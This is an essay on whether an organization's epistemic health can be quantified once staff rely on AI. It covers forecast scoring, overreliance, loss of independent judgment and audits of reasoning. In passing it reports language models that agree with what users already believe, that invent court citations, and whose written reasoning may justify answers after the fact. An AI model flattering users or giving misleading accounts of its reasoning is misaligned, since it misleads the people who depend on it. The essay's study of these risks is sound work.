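# Can the epistemic health of an organization using AI be quantified?

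## What there is to measure, and why AI makes it harder

An organization's epistemic health is how well it forms accurate beliefs, tests them and corrects its mistakes. A hospital in good epistemic health usually reaches the right diagnosis, and when it doesn't, somebody notices in time to change the treatment. A ministry can employ very able people and still be in poor epistemic health, for example if it plans its budget around a forecast that failed two years ago. Epistemic health depends partly on the talent of the staff, but also on who sees which documents, who feels free to object, and whether anyone goes back to check earlier conclusions.

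Psychologists, doctors, intelligence analysts and management researchers have long measured parts of epistemic health. They score forecasts, compare several experts' answers to the same case, count objections, and ask staff whether they dare to speak up. Artificial intelligence complicates all of these methods. Staff now ask large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and reply in ordinary language, to summarize evidence, draft recommendations and suggest decisions. This may well give an organization better answers, but the organization may also lose the ability to tell good answers from bad ones. A manager who watches only the results might not find out until the AI fails on something important.

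### Four parts of epistemic health

The epistemic health of a bank that lends to small firms includes four things. The first is the accuracy of its conclusions, meaning whether the firms it expected to repay do repay. The second is the quality of its reasoning, meaning whether the loan officers read the relevant accounts, considered evidence against their first impression and gave reasons that support the decision. The third is the independence of the people who judge, meaning whether they reach, or could reach, their conclusions without taking them from the AI or from one another. The fourth is the ability to notice and correct errors, which can be seen in how many of its bad loans the bank traces back to a mistake, how long that takes and whether it lends differently afterwards.

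An organization can do well on one of these parts and badly on another. In a boom almost every borrower repays, so a careless bank looks accurate. A careful loan officer can have bad luck and approve loans that default. Three officers can form their views in complete isolation from one another and all judge borrowers badly.

Competent people also do not guarantee a competent organization. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a decision in which nobody makes a mistake. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing, and an executive approves the recommendation. Along the way, the analyst's assumptions and doubts are lost. Hill calls this "qualification attrition", and it means the executive commits the organization for reasons they can no longer inspect. A one-page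 summary can avoid the problem by keeping the decisive assumption, which a long report can bury. Hill gives no data on how often this happens, but if the theory is right, testing the analyst, the AI and the manager separately would never reveal the problem.

### Outcomes and processes, reliability and validity

An outcome measure of epistemic health compares a conclusion with what turned out to be true, while a process measure examines how people arrived at it. Outcomes are hard to dispute, but they come late and sometimes never. A bank, for example, does not learn whether the firms it refused loans would have repaid. Reviewers can judge the process on the day of the decision, provided they can agree on what good reasoning looks like.

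The two kinds of measure can give different results for the same judge. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested language models on several stages of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of other conditions a doctor should keep in mind, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026). A hospital that scored only final answers would have missed this weakness, which is most likely to hurt a patient whose first diagnosis is wrong.

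Process measures may matter more as AI improves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that once AI systems exceed human knowledge in some area, people will have to judge them less by whether the output is correct and more by whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent. (Six of the eight authors work at Google DeepMind and two at Google Research.) The paper also notes that a model's written reasoning can be a plausible justification for an answer it had already reached, in which case a reviewer who grades that reasoning isn't assessing how the model reached the answer.

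A measure of either kind must also be reliable and valid. It is reliable if repeated measurements, or different raters, give the same result, and valid if it tracks the quality it is meant to track. A bathroom scale that shows the same number three times in a row is a reliable measure of weight, but weight has limited validity as a measure of fitness, because a weightlifter and a sedentary man may weigh the same. Validity is the more frequent worry with epistemic health, because most measures of it are proxies, measurable things that stand in for a quality nobody can measure directly.

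AI can make a measurement more reliable without making it more accurate. Suppose three reviewers grade the reasoning in a set of loan decisions, and each privately asks the same language model for a first opinion. Their grades will agree more closely, and the bank's statistician will report an improvement in reliability, even though the grades may be no closer to the truth.

### Three routes by which AI changes judgment

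People can hand the task over to the AI. A loan officer who used to read the accounts now reads the AI's recommendation, or only the list of approvals. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish over-reliance, which is a particular failure such as accepting a wrong output, from "overdependence", a lasting pattern in which the system replaces someone's own judgment. Either can occur without the other, which makes measurement harder. An officer who hands over only the work that the AI does correctly will never make an over-reliance error, but may still end up unable to assess a loan. Marchal and colleagues worry that an assistant that solves problems before its user has put them into words could weaken the user's habit of noticing what they don't know.

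People who still do the task themselves can also anchor on the AI's answer, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. A radiologist who sees "probable pneumonia" on the screen before looking at the X-ray still makes and signs the diagnosis. The file then appears to contain two independent opinions, but the radiologist's may partly repeat the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues list features of language models that encourage anchoring, including fluent, confident phrasing and a tendency to agree with what the user already believes. They also mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a model had invented. But people don't always defer to algorithms. Hill compares two groups of experiments: in one, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and in the other, they gave advice more weight because they thought it came from an algorithm. An organization therefore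 has to find out whether its own staff tend to defer to AI or avoid it.

Finally, AI can lead everyone to rely on the same source. Colleagues who once read different newspapers, called different contacts and held different prejudices may now ask the same model much the same question. Their agreement used to be at least modest evidence that they were right, but if they all consulted one model, it is mostly evidence of what the model answered. Buying several AI products may not solve this because, as Hill points out, different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing of the problem.

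### An invented case: more accurate, less independent

Suppose the bank sends each of 1,000 applications to three officers, who vote. Working alone, each officer judges 80 percent of applications correctly. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, though people who share an office probably make some of the same ones. Then all three are right on 512 applications and exactly two are right on another 384, so the majority is right on 896. Now the bank buys an AI system that is right on 92 percent, and the officers understandably adopt its answer every time.

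| Out of 1,000 applications | Three officers voting | Three officers following the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 896 | 920 |
| Wrong decisions | 104 | 80 |
| Wrong, but one officer had objected | 96 | 0 |
| Wrong, and nobody had objected | 8 | 80 |

The bank makes 24 fewer mistakes, but the number of mistakes that no officer objected to has risen tenfold. Under the old arrangement, the officers split on 480 applications and got a fifth of them wrong. They agreed on the other 520 and got about 1.5 percent of those wrong, so a manager with time to reopen some files could start with the split votes. Under the new arrangement, every vote is unanimous and 8 percent of the decisions are wrong, so a manager can no longer use the votes to find the mistakes.

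Which arrangement is better depends on whether the bank rechecks split files and how many mistakes that corrects, which neither the accuracy score nor the independence score measures. If the bank never reopened those files, the officers' objections did not help it and the AI is an improvement. If a second look corrected a quarter of the 96 mistakes and changed no correct decisions, the officers would match the AI's 80 errors. If it corrected half, they would make fewer errors than the AI. The bank could also have the officers vote before they see the AI's answer and recheck the files where they disagree with it, but it would then be paying for the labour it had hoped to save.

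### Whether independence is worth measuring

The officers in that example were only slightly worse than their AI, but the gap can be far larger in medicine. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and revise their working diagnosis as results come in. The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more ordinary emergency cases. According to *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026), the system was right on 83 percent of the difficult cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians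 with textbooks and online references and 22 percent for physicians without them. On the emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians scored 47 percent.

Those physicians worked individually, without the specialist colleagues they might have consulted in a hospital, and the cases were simulations, so the study did not establish whether patients would fare better. Still, it would be a mistake to give these limits too much weight. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Science* in April 2026, in which a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors on tests that included actual cases from a Boston emergency department.

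A sceptic can question whether a hospital should care if its doctors can reach a diagnosis on their own. Organizations often drop skills when a tool does the job better and use the time saved for something else, and few people regret the decline of mental arithmetic or the slide rule. Adding a human does not reliably help either. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments on people working with AI and found that, on average, the combination did no better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Hill takes this finding as a reason to ask when human intervention adds value and when it gets in the way.

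Ibrahim and colleagues respond to the calculator comparison by arguing that losing mental arithmetic is tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes of an error are usually low. Language models are not yet reliably correct across the areas in which people use them, and the skills at risk (critical reasoning, writing, judgment) are broad ones that people also need in order to evaluate everything else, including the AI. The argument about breadth seems stronger than the one about reliability, which weakens as models improve. Calculators are also not quite the right standard for reliability, since the alternative to the AI is often a person. A system that is wrong on a fifth of emergency cases is far less reliable than a calculator, but the physicians in the same test were wrong on more than half.

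The most common argument for keeping independent judgment is that someone must catch the AI's errors. Microsoft's figures support this argument but also show its limits. Suppose, for simplicity, that the physicians' successes on the difficult cases were unrelated to the system's. Then in every hundred such cases, only the physician would be right in about 6 and only the system in about 53. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would gain the 6 and lose the 53, while one who could recognise the 6 would raise the hospital's score from 83 to 89. The real number is probably below 6, since a case that baffles the system may well baffle the physician too. A weaker judge can therefore be a valuable check, but only if that judge errs on different cases and has some sense of when to insist. The checker need not be human. Marchal and colleagues suggest a separate "verifier" system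 to adjudicate when two AI agents conflict, which would help to the extent that the verifier does not make the same errors as the agents.

Shared failure is a stronger consideration, and I think the strongest, because it applies even when the AI is better on average. One doctor's misconception harms that doctor's patients, but a flaw in a system used by many hospitals harms patients in all of them at once. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that common vulnerabilities of this sort can amplify failures across infrastructure, health care and public safety. Average accuracy measured before such a failure would show nothing unusual.

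Dependence on a supplier is a more mixed case. A hospital whose doctors can no longer diagnose unaided has little bargaining power when the price goes up or the service gets worse. But *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, 2025), the preprint of the Microsoft study, reported that the step-by-step method improved results with models from six different families, including OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's. That makes it easier to change the underlying model, though the hospital still needs people who know medicine to judge whether the replacement is as good.

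Accountability, the obligation to explain a decision to someone entitled to question it, also matters. Patients, courts and shareholders expect a person to answer for what an organization does, and a person who merely passed on a recommendation can explain little. Hill notes, however, that even an opaque system can support a well-grounded decision if evidence of its past performance, limits and uncertainty reaches the person who signs. Accountability thus requires people who can question the AI's answer, but they need not be able to produce it themselves.

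This doesn't mean an organization must preserve independent judgment in every task, but it is a reason to measure that judgment. Whether managers want to keep a skill or let it go, they need to know how often their own staff are right where the AI is wrong, and whether the staff can tell when this happens.

### Why the problem is still open

In March 2026 Marchal and colleagues, who work at a company that builds these systems, called the quantification of collective epistemic health an open problem. They added that loss of skill may take years to show, and that the technology changes so fast that the findings of any long study may not apply to the systems in use when it ends. Even the Microsoft work, which tested diagnoses on simulated cases and did not have to wait for anyone's skills to fade, appeared in *Science* sixteen months after its June 2025 preprint.

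The Google paper is about the knowledge of whole societies. Measuring a single organization is easier because it knows who its staff are, keeps records of their decisions and can ask some of them to work without the AI for a week. But it cannot speed up effects that take a long time to appear, or stop its supplier from replacing the model during the study. It also cannot go back and test its staff before they had the AI, so an organization that wants that comparison has to collect the data early, when nothing seems to be wrong. The planned hospital trial of Microsoft's system depends on a similar comparison. Researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations, according to EconoTimes, so the trial needs physicians who can still make those evaluations.

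## Scoring an organization's forecasts

An organization cannot go back and test its staff as they were before they had AI, but it can score the predictions in their old budgets, market reports and threat assessments. The outcomes of many of these predictions are now known. To score them, somebody has to find the predictions, assign a probability to each, establish what happened, and compute how far the probabilities were from the outcomes.

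In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored the forecasts of 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises senior officials on developments abroad. The forecasts run from March 2005 to December 2011, so no language model influenced them.

### From a report to a score

The analysts' reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter explained past or present events, and another 15 percent were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely"). The remaining 2,315 were plain forecasts. Mandel and Barnes kept only these, and counted a forecast once even if the report repeated it.

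Turning words into probabilities was easier here than it would be in most organizations, because the analysts had done it themselves. In the internal versions of their reports, they rated most forecasts on a scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. For example, they gave one "very unlikely" forecast a 1 and one "almost certain" forecast a 9. About 16 percent of the forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" and "might", which were too imprecise to convert. An organization without such a scale needs somebody to assign the numbers afterwards, preferably a person who doesn't know how things turned out, because someone who knows that a merger collapsed may be tempted to read "some risk of delay" as a warning of the collapse.

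Two outside experts recorded the outcomes, and they agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both coded to test reliability. About a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had no clear outcome, usually because the wording was loose. For example, a forecast that relations between two countries will worsen is neither right nor wrong if they quarrel over trade but sign a defence pact. Mandel and Barnes excluded these forecasts, along with 30 by teams and 18 with incomplete data, which left 1,514.

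The last step is to compute the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An analyst who gives 90 percent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074. Squaring the difference gives analysts a reason to state what they believe. If an analyst thinks an event has probability p and states f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest, and therefore best, when f equals p. A unit can still improve its average by choosing easy questions.

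### What the score is made of

A single average does not explain why a unit did well. In a quiet region, an analyst can score well by predicting calm every time. Statisticians therefore split the score into three terms:

Brier score = outcome variance − discrimination + calibration error

Suppose a unit makes 100 forecasts and uses only two probabilities.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
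|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

Half of all the events happened, so the outcome variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Someone who knew this overall share and forecast it every time would also score 0.25. Discrimination measures how far the share in each row is from the overall share. Both rows are 0.3 away, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. Calibration error measures how far the share in each row is from the stated probability. Both rows are 0.1 away, so calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. (With unequal rows, each counts in proportion to its number of forecasts.) The score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17.

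For the Canadian unit, the sum is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. The unit's forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variation in outcomes (0.182 / 0.240). In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political experts' forecasts accounted for about 20 percent.

That comparison may favour the analysts. Tetlock set the questions for his experts, whereas the analysts wrote their own, and nobody else forecast the same events. The outcome variance doesn't measure difficulty either, since a list of half obvious yeses and half obvious noes would have the highest possible variance and be trivially easy to forecast. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts may also have done better because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers, while Tetlock's experts were anonymous. They add that managers reviewed each forecast and colleagues often commented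 on it, so the score may describe the organization more than any one analyst, as a measure of epistemic health should.

### What the Canadian scores showed

If a probability above 50 percent counts as a yes and anything else as a no, 94 percent of the forecasts were right. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at separating events from non-events, and the whole unit was better at this on questions that the coders rated as easier. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were too close to 50 percent, particularly on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policy.

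A formula can partly correct underconfident forecasts. Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a), which pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1 when a is greater than 1. They found that a = 2.2 worked best, which turns 75 percent into about 92 percent. After they rounded the results to the unit's own scale, the calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.002. However, they fitted the correction to the same forecasts on which they tested it, and they warn other organizations not to copy it without studying their own record. The rounded version is also risky because it turns every forecast of 9 out of 10 into a certainty, and a certain forecast that turns out wrong gets the worst possible score, 1.

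The correction required no knowledge of the Middle East. An organization can therefore improve its calibration without understanding its subject any better. The formula does not improve discrimination, however, because it never reverses the order of two forecasts. When a unit's score changes, it is worth checking which term changed.

The excluded forecasts might have been the bad ones, so Mandel and Barnes put them back in two separate tests. Counting the ambiguous outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the evidence, raised the score to 0.090. Treating the vague "could" and "might" forecasts as 50 percent raised it to 0.097. Neither result changes the conclusion about the unit. For an organization setting up its own scoring, counting vague forecasts as 50 percent is also more practical than dropping them, because each one then scores 0.25 whatever happens and analysts gain nothing by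 hedging.

These scores measure the probabilities the analysts had in mind, but the finished reports contained only words, which officials may have understood differently. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had attached numbers. But accuracy was substantially lower when readers relied on their own interpretation of the verbal terms. Decision makers can therefore be less well informed than the analysts, and a Brier score computed only from the analysts' numbers would miss this.

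### Finance chiefs and small firms

Companies forecast constantly but seldom publish the results, so most of the evidence on them comes from surveys. Every quarter, Duke University asks finance chiefs to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also give a low figure that they think the return has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If the group were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the two figures 80 percent of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) examined more than 13,300 of these forecasts and found that it did so 36 percent of the time.

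The finance chiefs' calibration did not improve afterwards. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added surveys up to 2017 and found that the chiefs' ranges had contained the S&P 500's return only 24 percent of the time since mid-2011. Their central forecasts averaged 5 percent, the same as the actual average return, but their ranges were far too narrow, at about 14 percentage points wide when the historical record implied about 41.

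Boutros and colleagues also tracked whether individual chiefs learned from their mistakes, one of the few direct measurements of error correction among executives. After a miss, the chiefs widened their next range by only about 2 percentage points. They widened it less with each further miss, and by the ninth they did not widen it at all. Those who were most overconfident at the start adjusted least.

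All these people forecast the same index, however, so the 14,800 forecasts that Boutros and colleagues traced to individual chiefs cover fewer than twenty separate years of returns. When the market crashed in 2008, none of the 280 chiefs who answered in the first quarter had given a wide enough range. One more crash, or one fewer, would noticeably change the hit rate. The width of the ranges is better evidence of overconfidence because it doesn't depend on what the market did next. Although predicting the stock market isn't a finance chief's job, Ben-David and colleagues found that chiefs who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms.

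Small firms forecast even their own sales poorly. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) worked with a large payments company and asked 6,594 American firms, over five years, to predict their next quarter's revenue through it. The payments company's records supplied the outcomes, so the scoring didn't depend on the firms' own reports. Only 18 percent of the forecasts came within 10 percent of the actual figure, and on average the firms were 16 percent too optimistic. Among firms that answered at least eight times, differences between firms explained more than 30 percent of the forecast errors. This suggests that a tendency to misjudge is partly a stable trait of a firm that repeated scoring can detect.

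The same researchers tested four ways to improve forecasts in randomized trials. Showing firms a dashboard of their past sales raised the share of accurate forecasts by about 2 percentage points, and every additional $100 of prize money raised it by 0.9 points. Training had no measurable effect, and neither did an exercise in imagining good and bad scenarios. Neither improvement lasted into later rounds of the survey.

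Training worked much better in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers, who were overconfident by only 3 percent. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1 percent. The volunteers were keen enough to sign up for a tournament and forecast hundreds of questions with definite answers, whereas the shop owners forecast one number about every six months. A company that wants calibrated managers probably has to score them often, on questions that resolve quickly.

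### Betting inside the company

A company can also collect forecasts through an internal prediction market. Employees trade contracts that pay out if, say, a product launches by September, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and the industrial conglomerate Koch Industries. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had an average squared error 25 percent lower than those of the company's experts. This could be luck, since the comparison covered only 78 sales figures (six models over thirteen weeks) and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

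The markets at Google were biased towards optimism. Members of a project's team and their friends made about a tenth of the trades, usually betting on good outcomes, but more experienced traders bet against them and the bias faded over time.

The gap between the market's forecast and the official plan may be more informative about epistemic health than the market's accuracy. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and its employees had been betting heavily against the goal. At a company meeting, a senior executive said that the staff had seen this coming, joked about "the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and announced that management had changed the plan. The company made the hire that quarter. The staff knew something that the official goals did not reflect, and their bets quantified it. A single anecdote cannot show how often this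 happens.

Internal prediction markets tend to stay small and depend on enthusiasts. Google's first one ended when the people who founded it left and nobody knew what to do with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, and staff started another in 2020. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), whose author created that second market and now runs an AI forecasting company, describes trials at Microsoft and in American and British intelligence as small too. It also reports that Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years with very little effect on institutions. An organization can ignore an excellent forecast, so a good score is little evidence that anyone with authority believed it.

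### Why few organizations keep score

Intelligence agencies are unusual because forecasts are part of their product, yet Mandel and Irwin found in 2021 that most agencies still did not track how accurate their forecasts were. Mandel and Barnes had listed four reasons in 2014: analysts seldom used numbers and many resisted doing so, agencies didn't routinely record what happened, behavioural scientists had only recently offered them clear guidance on measurement, and some people may have feared what a scorecard would reveal.

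That fear can be rational for an individual manager. Scoring forecasts takes effort now and may produce embarrassing figures later, while the benefit goes mostly to whoever reads the forecasts. Small firms also often have nobody to do the work. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 45 percent of American firms with at least 500 employees had professional sales forecasters, compared with 7 percent of firms with fewer than ten. Professional forecasters don't necessarily record their past errors, so the share of firms that score their own forecasts is presumably lower.

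### How long a decline takes to show

An organization that scores its forecasts will still be slow to notice a decline, because individual Brier scores vary widely. One 90 percent forecast that fails adds as much to the total as 81 that succeed. If a unit averaged 0.074, like the Canadian one, and gave every forecast either 90 or 10 percent, the standard deviation of its individual scores (roughly, their typical distance from the average) would be about 0.22. The calculation below uses 0.23, because the spread grows as more forecasts fail.

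Suppose a unit's true average worsens by 0.03, which in the Canadian case would mean going from 0.074 to 0.104. That is roughly what happens if four more in every hundred forecasts turn from confident successes into confident failures. Suppose also that the unit wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the change and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of forecasts it needs in each period, before and after, is

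2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.23² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 920

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard statistical values for those two risks. The Canadian unit produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year. It would need about four years of forecasts before the decline and four years after it, and then up to a year more for the last outcomes to arrive.

| Rise in the average Brier score | Forecasts needed in each period | Years of the Canadian unit's output in each period |
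|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 230 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 920 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 2,070 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 8,290 | 38 |

A unit whose scores varied less would need fewer forecasts. If the standard deviation were 0.15, about 390 forecasts in each period would be enough to detect a rise of 0.03. But the formula assumes that forecasts are independent, and forecasts about one region are not. A single coup can make twenty of them wrong at once, so more forecasts are needed. Harder questions in the later period would also look like a loss of skill.

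A unit that started scoring its forecasts when it bought its first AI system would probably have switched to a different system before its Brier score showed that its forecasts had become less accurate. Larger organizations that make thousands of short-term forecasts, such as retailers predicting weekly sales, can detect a decline much sooner.

### Forecasting with AI

AI may make executives worse forecasters, according to one experiment. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives predicted the share price of the AI chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Some then discussed the question with their peers, while others consulted ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers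 became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

The evidence that ChatGPT made people more optimistic is stronger than the evidence that it made their forecasts less accurate. Each participant supplied evidence about optimism, but they all forecast one stock over a short period. If Nvidia's price had soared, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate, and the article would have reported the opposite result. The study also tested only ChatGPT as it was by mid-2025.

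The optimism may recur with other stocks. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend recent trends too far, expect returns that are too high and give ranges that are too narrow. However, the 2024 version found ChatGPT's ranges much less overconfident than those of the finance chiefs in the Duke survey, so a chief might have been better calibrated by copying the model's range.

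A larger trial suggests the opposite. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, reports that an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, raised the accuracy of human forecasters by 24 to 28 percent in a study with 991 participants. This result may differ from the Nvidia one because of the questions, the way the assistant worked or bad luck with a single stock. Neither study followed anyone long enough to show how regular use affects a person's own skill.

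By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions drawn from prediction platforms.

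For that comparison, the institute extrapolates from superforecasters' predictions it last collected in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that only 57 resolved questions from prediction platforms went into the superforecasters' score. With so few questions, "indistinguishable" doesn't rule out a real difference in either direction.

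Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professional forecasters and AI systems the same new questions each season. In mid-2025 its professionals led the bots by about 20 points a question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance, though four of the professionals outscored every bot. In the Metaculus Cup, the platform's open tournament, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had doubted that they could compete.

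An organization that buys a chatbot will not automatically forecast this well. A team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by about 12 points a question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT are about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, and so will match top humans by the end of 2026. He adds that nobody yet knows how well the results carry over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones. Organizations ask many conditional questions, such as whether sales will fall if they raise the price, and they also ask questions that depend on private information. Still, few staff are superforecasters, and the small firms in Bloom and colleagues' survey had plenty of room to improve, so many organizations should expect AI to improve their scores.

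### Why a better score may not mean better staff

Once staff use AI, their Brier score depends on their own skill, the quality of the tool and how well they combine the two. A single score cannot separate these effects. Suppose a unit had the following scores but recorded only the last row.

| Average Brier score | Before the AI | First year with AI | Third year with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
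| AI working alone | – | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Staff using the AI | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The recorded score improves throughout. In the first year, the staff's forecasts with the AI are better than the AI's own. By the third year they are no better, and without the AI the staff would forecast considerably worse than they did before they had it. The record would look the same if the staff had kept their skill and found the AI's answer convincing every time. Splitting the score into its three terms does not distinguish these two cases, since a good model can supply both discrimination and calibration.

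An organization can easily improve its scoring by saving the AI's own forecast on each question. The difference between the AI's score and the final forecast's score shows whether the staff make the forecasts better or worse. If the two scores are equal, the staff may be copying the AI, or they may be changing its forecasts as often for the worse as for the better. Checking how often the two forecasts differ will usually show which. Because both are scored on the same questions, hard questions worsen both scores, and much of the random variation cancels out. If the two scores on a question have a correlation of 0.8, about 180 questions are enough to detect a difference of 0.03, which is less than a year of the Canadian unit's output.

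To fill in the top row of the table, staff have to write down a probability before they see the AI's answer, at least on a sample of questions. Scoring these first probabilities also lets the unit track its own skill from year to year, although it again needs about 920 forecasts in each period to detect a decline of 0.03. Staff who have just read an AI summary of the evidence are not really working alone, even if they have not yet asked the AI for a probability.

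## Rating the reasoning behind decisions

Scoring forecasts works only for decisions that rest on a prediction somebody can check. When a hospital closes a ward or a ministry awards a contract, there may be no such prediction, but the organization can still examine how it decided. In a decision audit, reviewers read the documents behind a decision and rate the reasoning against fixed standards, whatever the outcome. For example, they check whether the writers considered other options and addressed evidence against their conclusion. As with old forecasts, reviewers can also rate decisions made before the organization had AI, if it kept the records.

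### Why results mislead

Reviewers who know how a decision turned out tend to judge the reasoning by the result. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Students read about a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose doctor decided to perform a bypass operation. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. In one version of the story the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision as better when he lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. Those the researchers asked agreed that the outcome should not affect such ratings, but it affected theirs anyway.

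If the operation was the right choice, a hospital that performs it on a hundred such patients will make a hundred good decisions and lose about eight patients. Auditors swayed by results would criticise the decisions in those eight cases and learn nothing from the other 92.

The result of a single decision can be some evidence of how well it was made. For example, a patient's death may lead the hospital to discover that the doctor overlooked an allergy in the notes. Baron and Hershey excluded this possibility by giving the students everything the doctor knew, but a real reviewer can seldom be sure of having all of it. A practical approach is for reviewers to rate the reasoning and record the score before they look at the result.

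### Nine standards for an intelligence report

The American intelligence agencies have the best-documented system for rating reasoning. After they failed to foresee the September 11 attacks and wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress passed a law in 2004 that created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to oversee them and required regular reviews of their analysis. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, sets nine standards for the reasoning in a report and requires every agency to evaluate its own reports against them.

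| Standard | What a rater looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | A description of where the information came from and how credible it is |
| 2. Uncertainty | How likely the conclusion is, and why the analyst is unsure |
| 3. Assumptions | A clear line between information, assumptions and judgments, and what follows if an assumption is wrong |
| 4. Alternatives | An assessment of other plausible explanations or outcomes |
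| 5. Relevance | What the findings imply for the officials who will read them |
| 6. Argument | A clear main message that the evidence supports, with contrary evidence acknowledged |
| 7. Change | How the conclusions differ from those of earlier reports |
| 8. Accuracy | Clear and precise judgments, including difficult ones |
| 9. Visuals | Charts, maps or tables where they help |

Each agency submits a sample of its reports for grading (National Intelligence University, 2024). The raters use a 26-page guide that ODNI has not published, but van Gelder (2019) describes it in detail in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*. For eight of the standards, raters choose between poor, fair, good and excellent, worth 0 to 3 points. For accuracy, they choose between "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how definite a judgment is. Nobody at this stage checks whether the judgment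 came true. Two raters agree on a score for each report and write comments to explain it, and a third checks their work.

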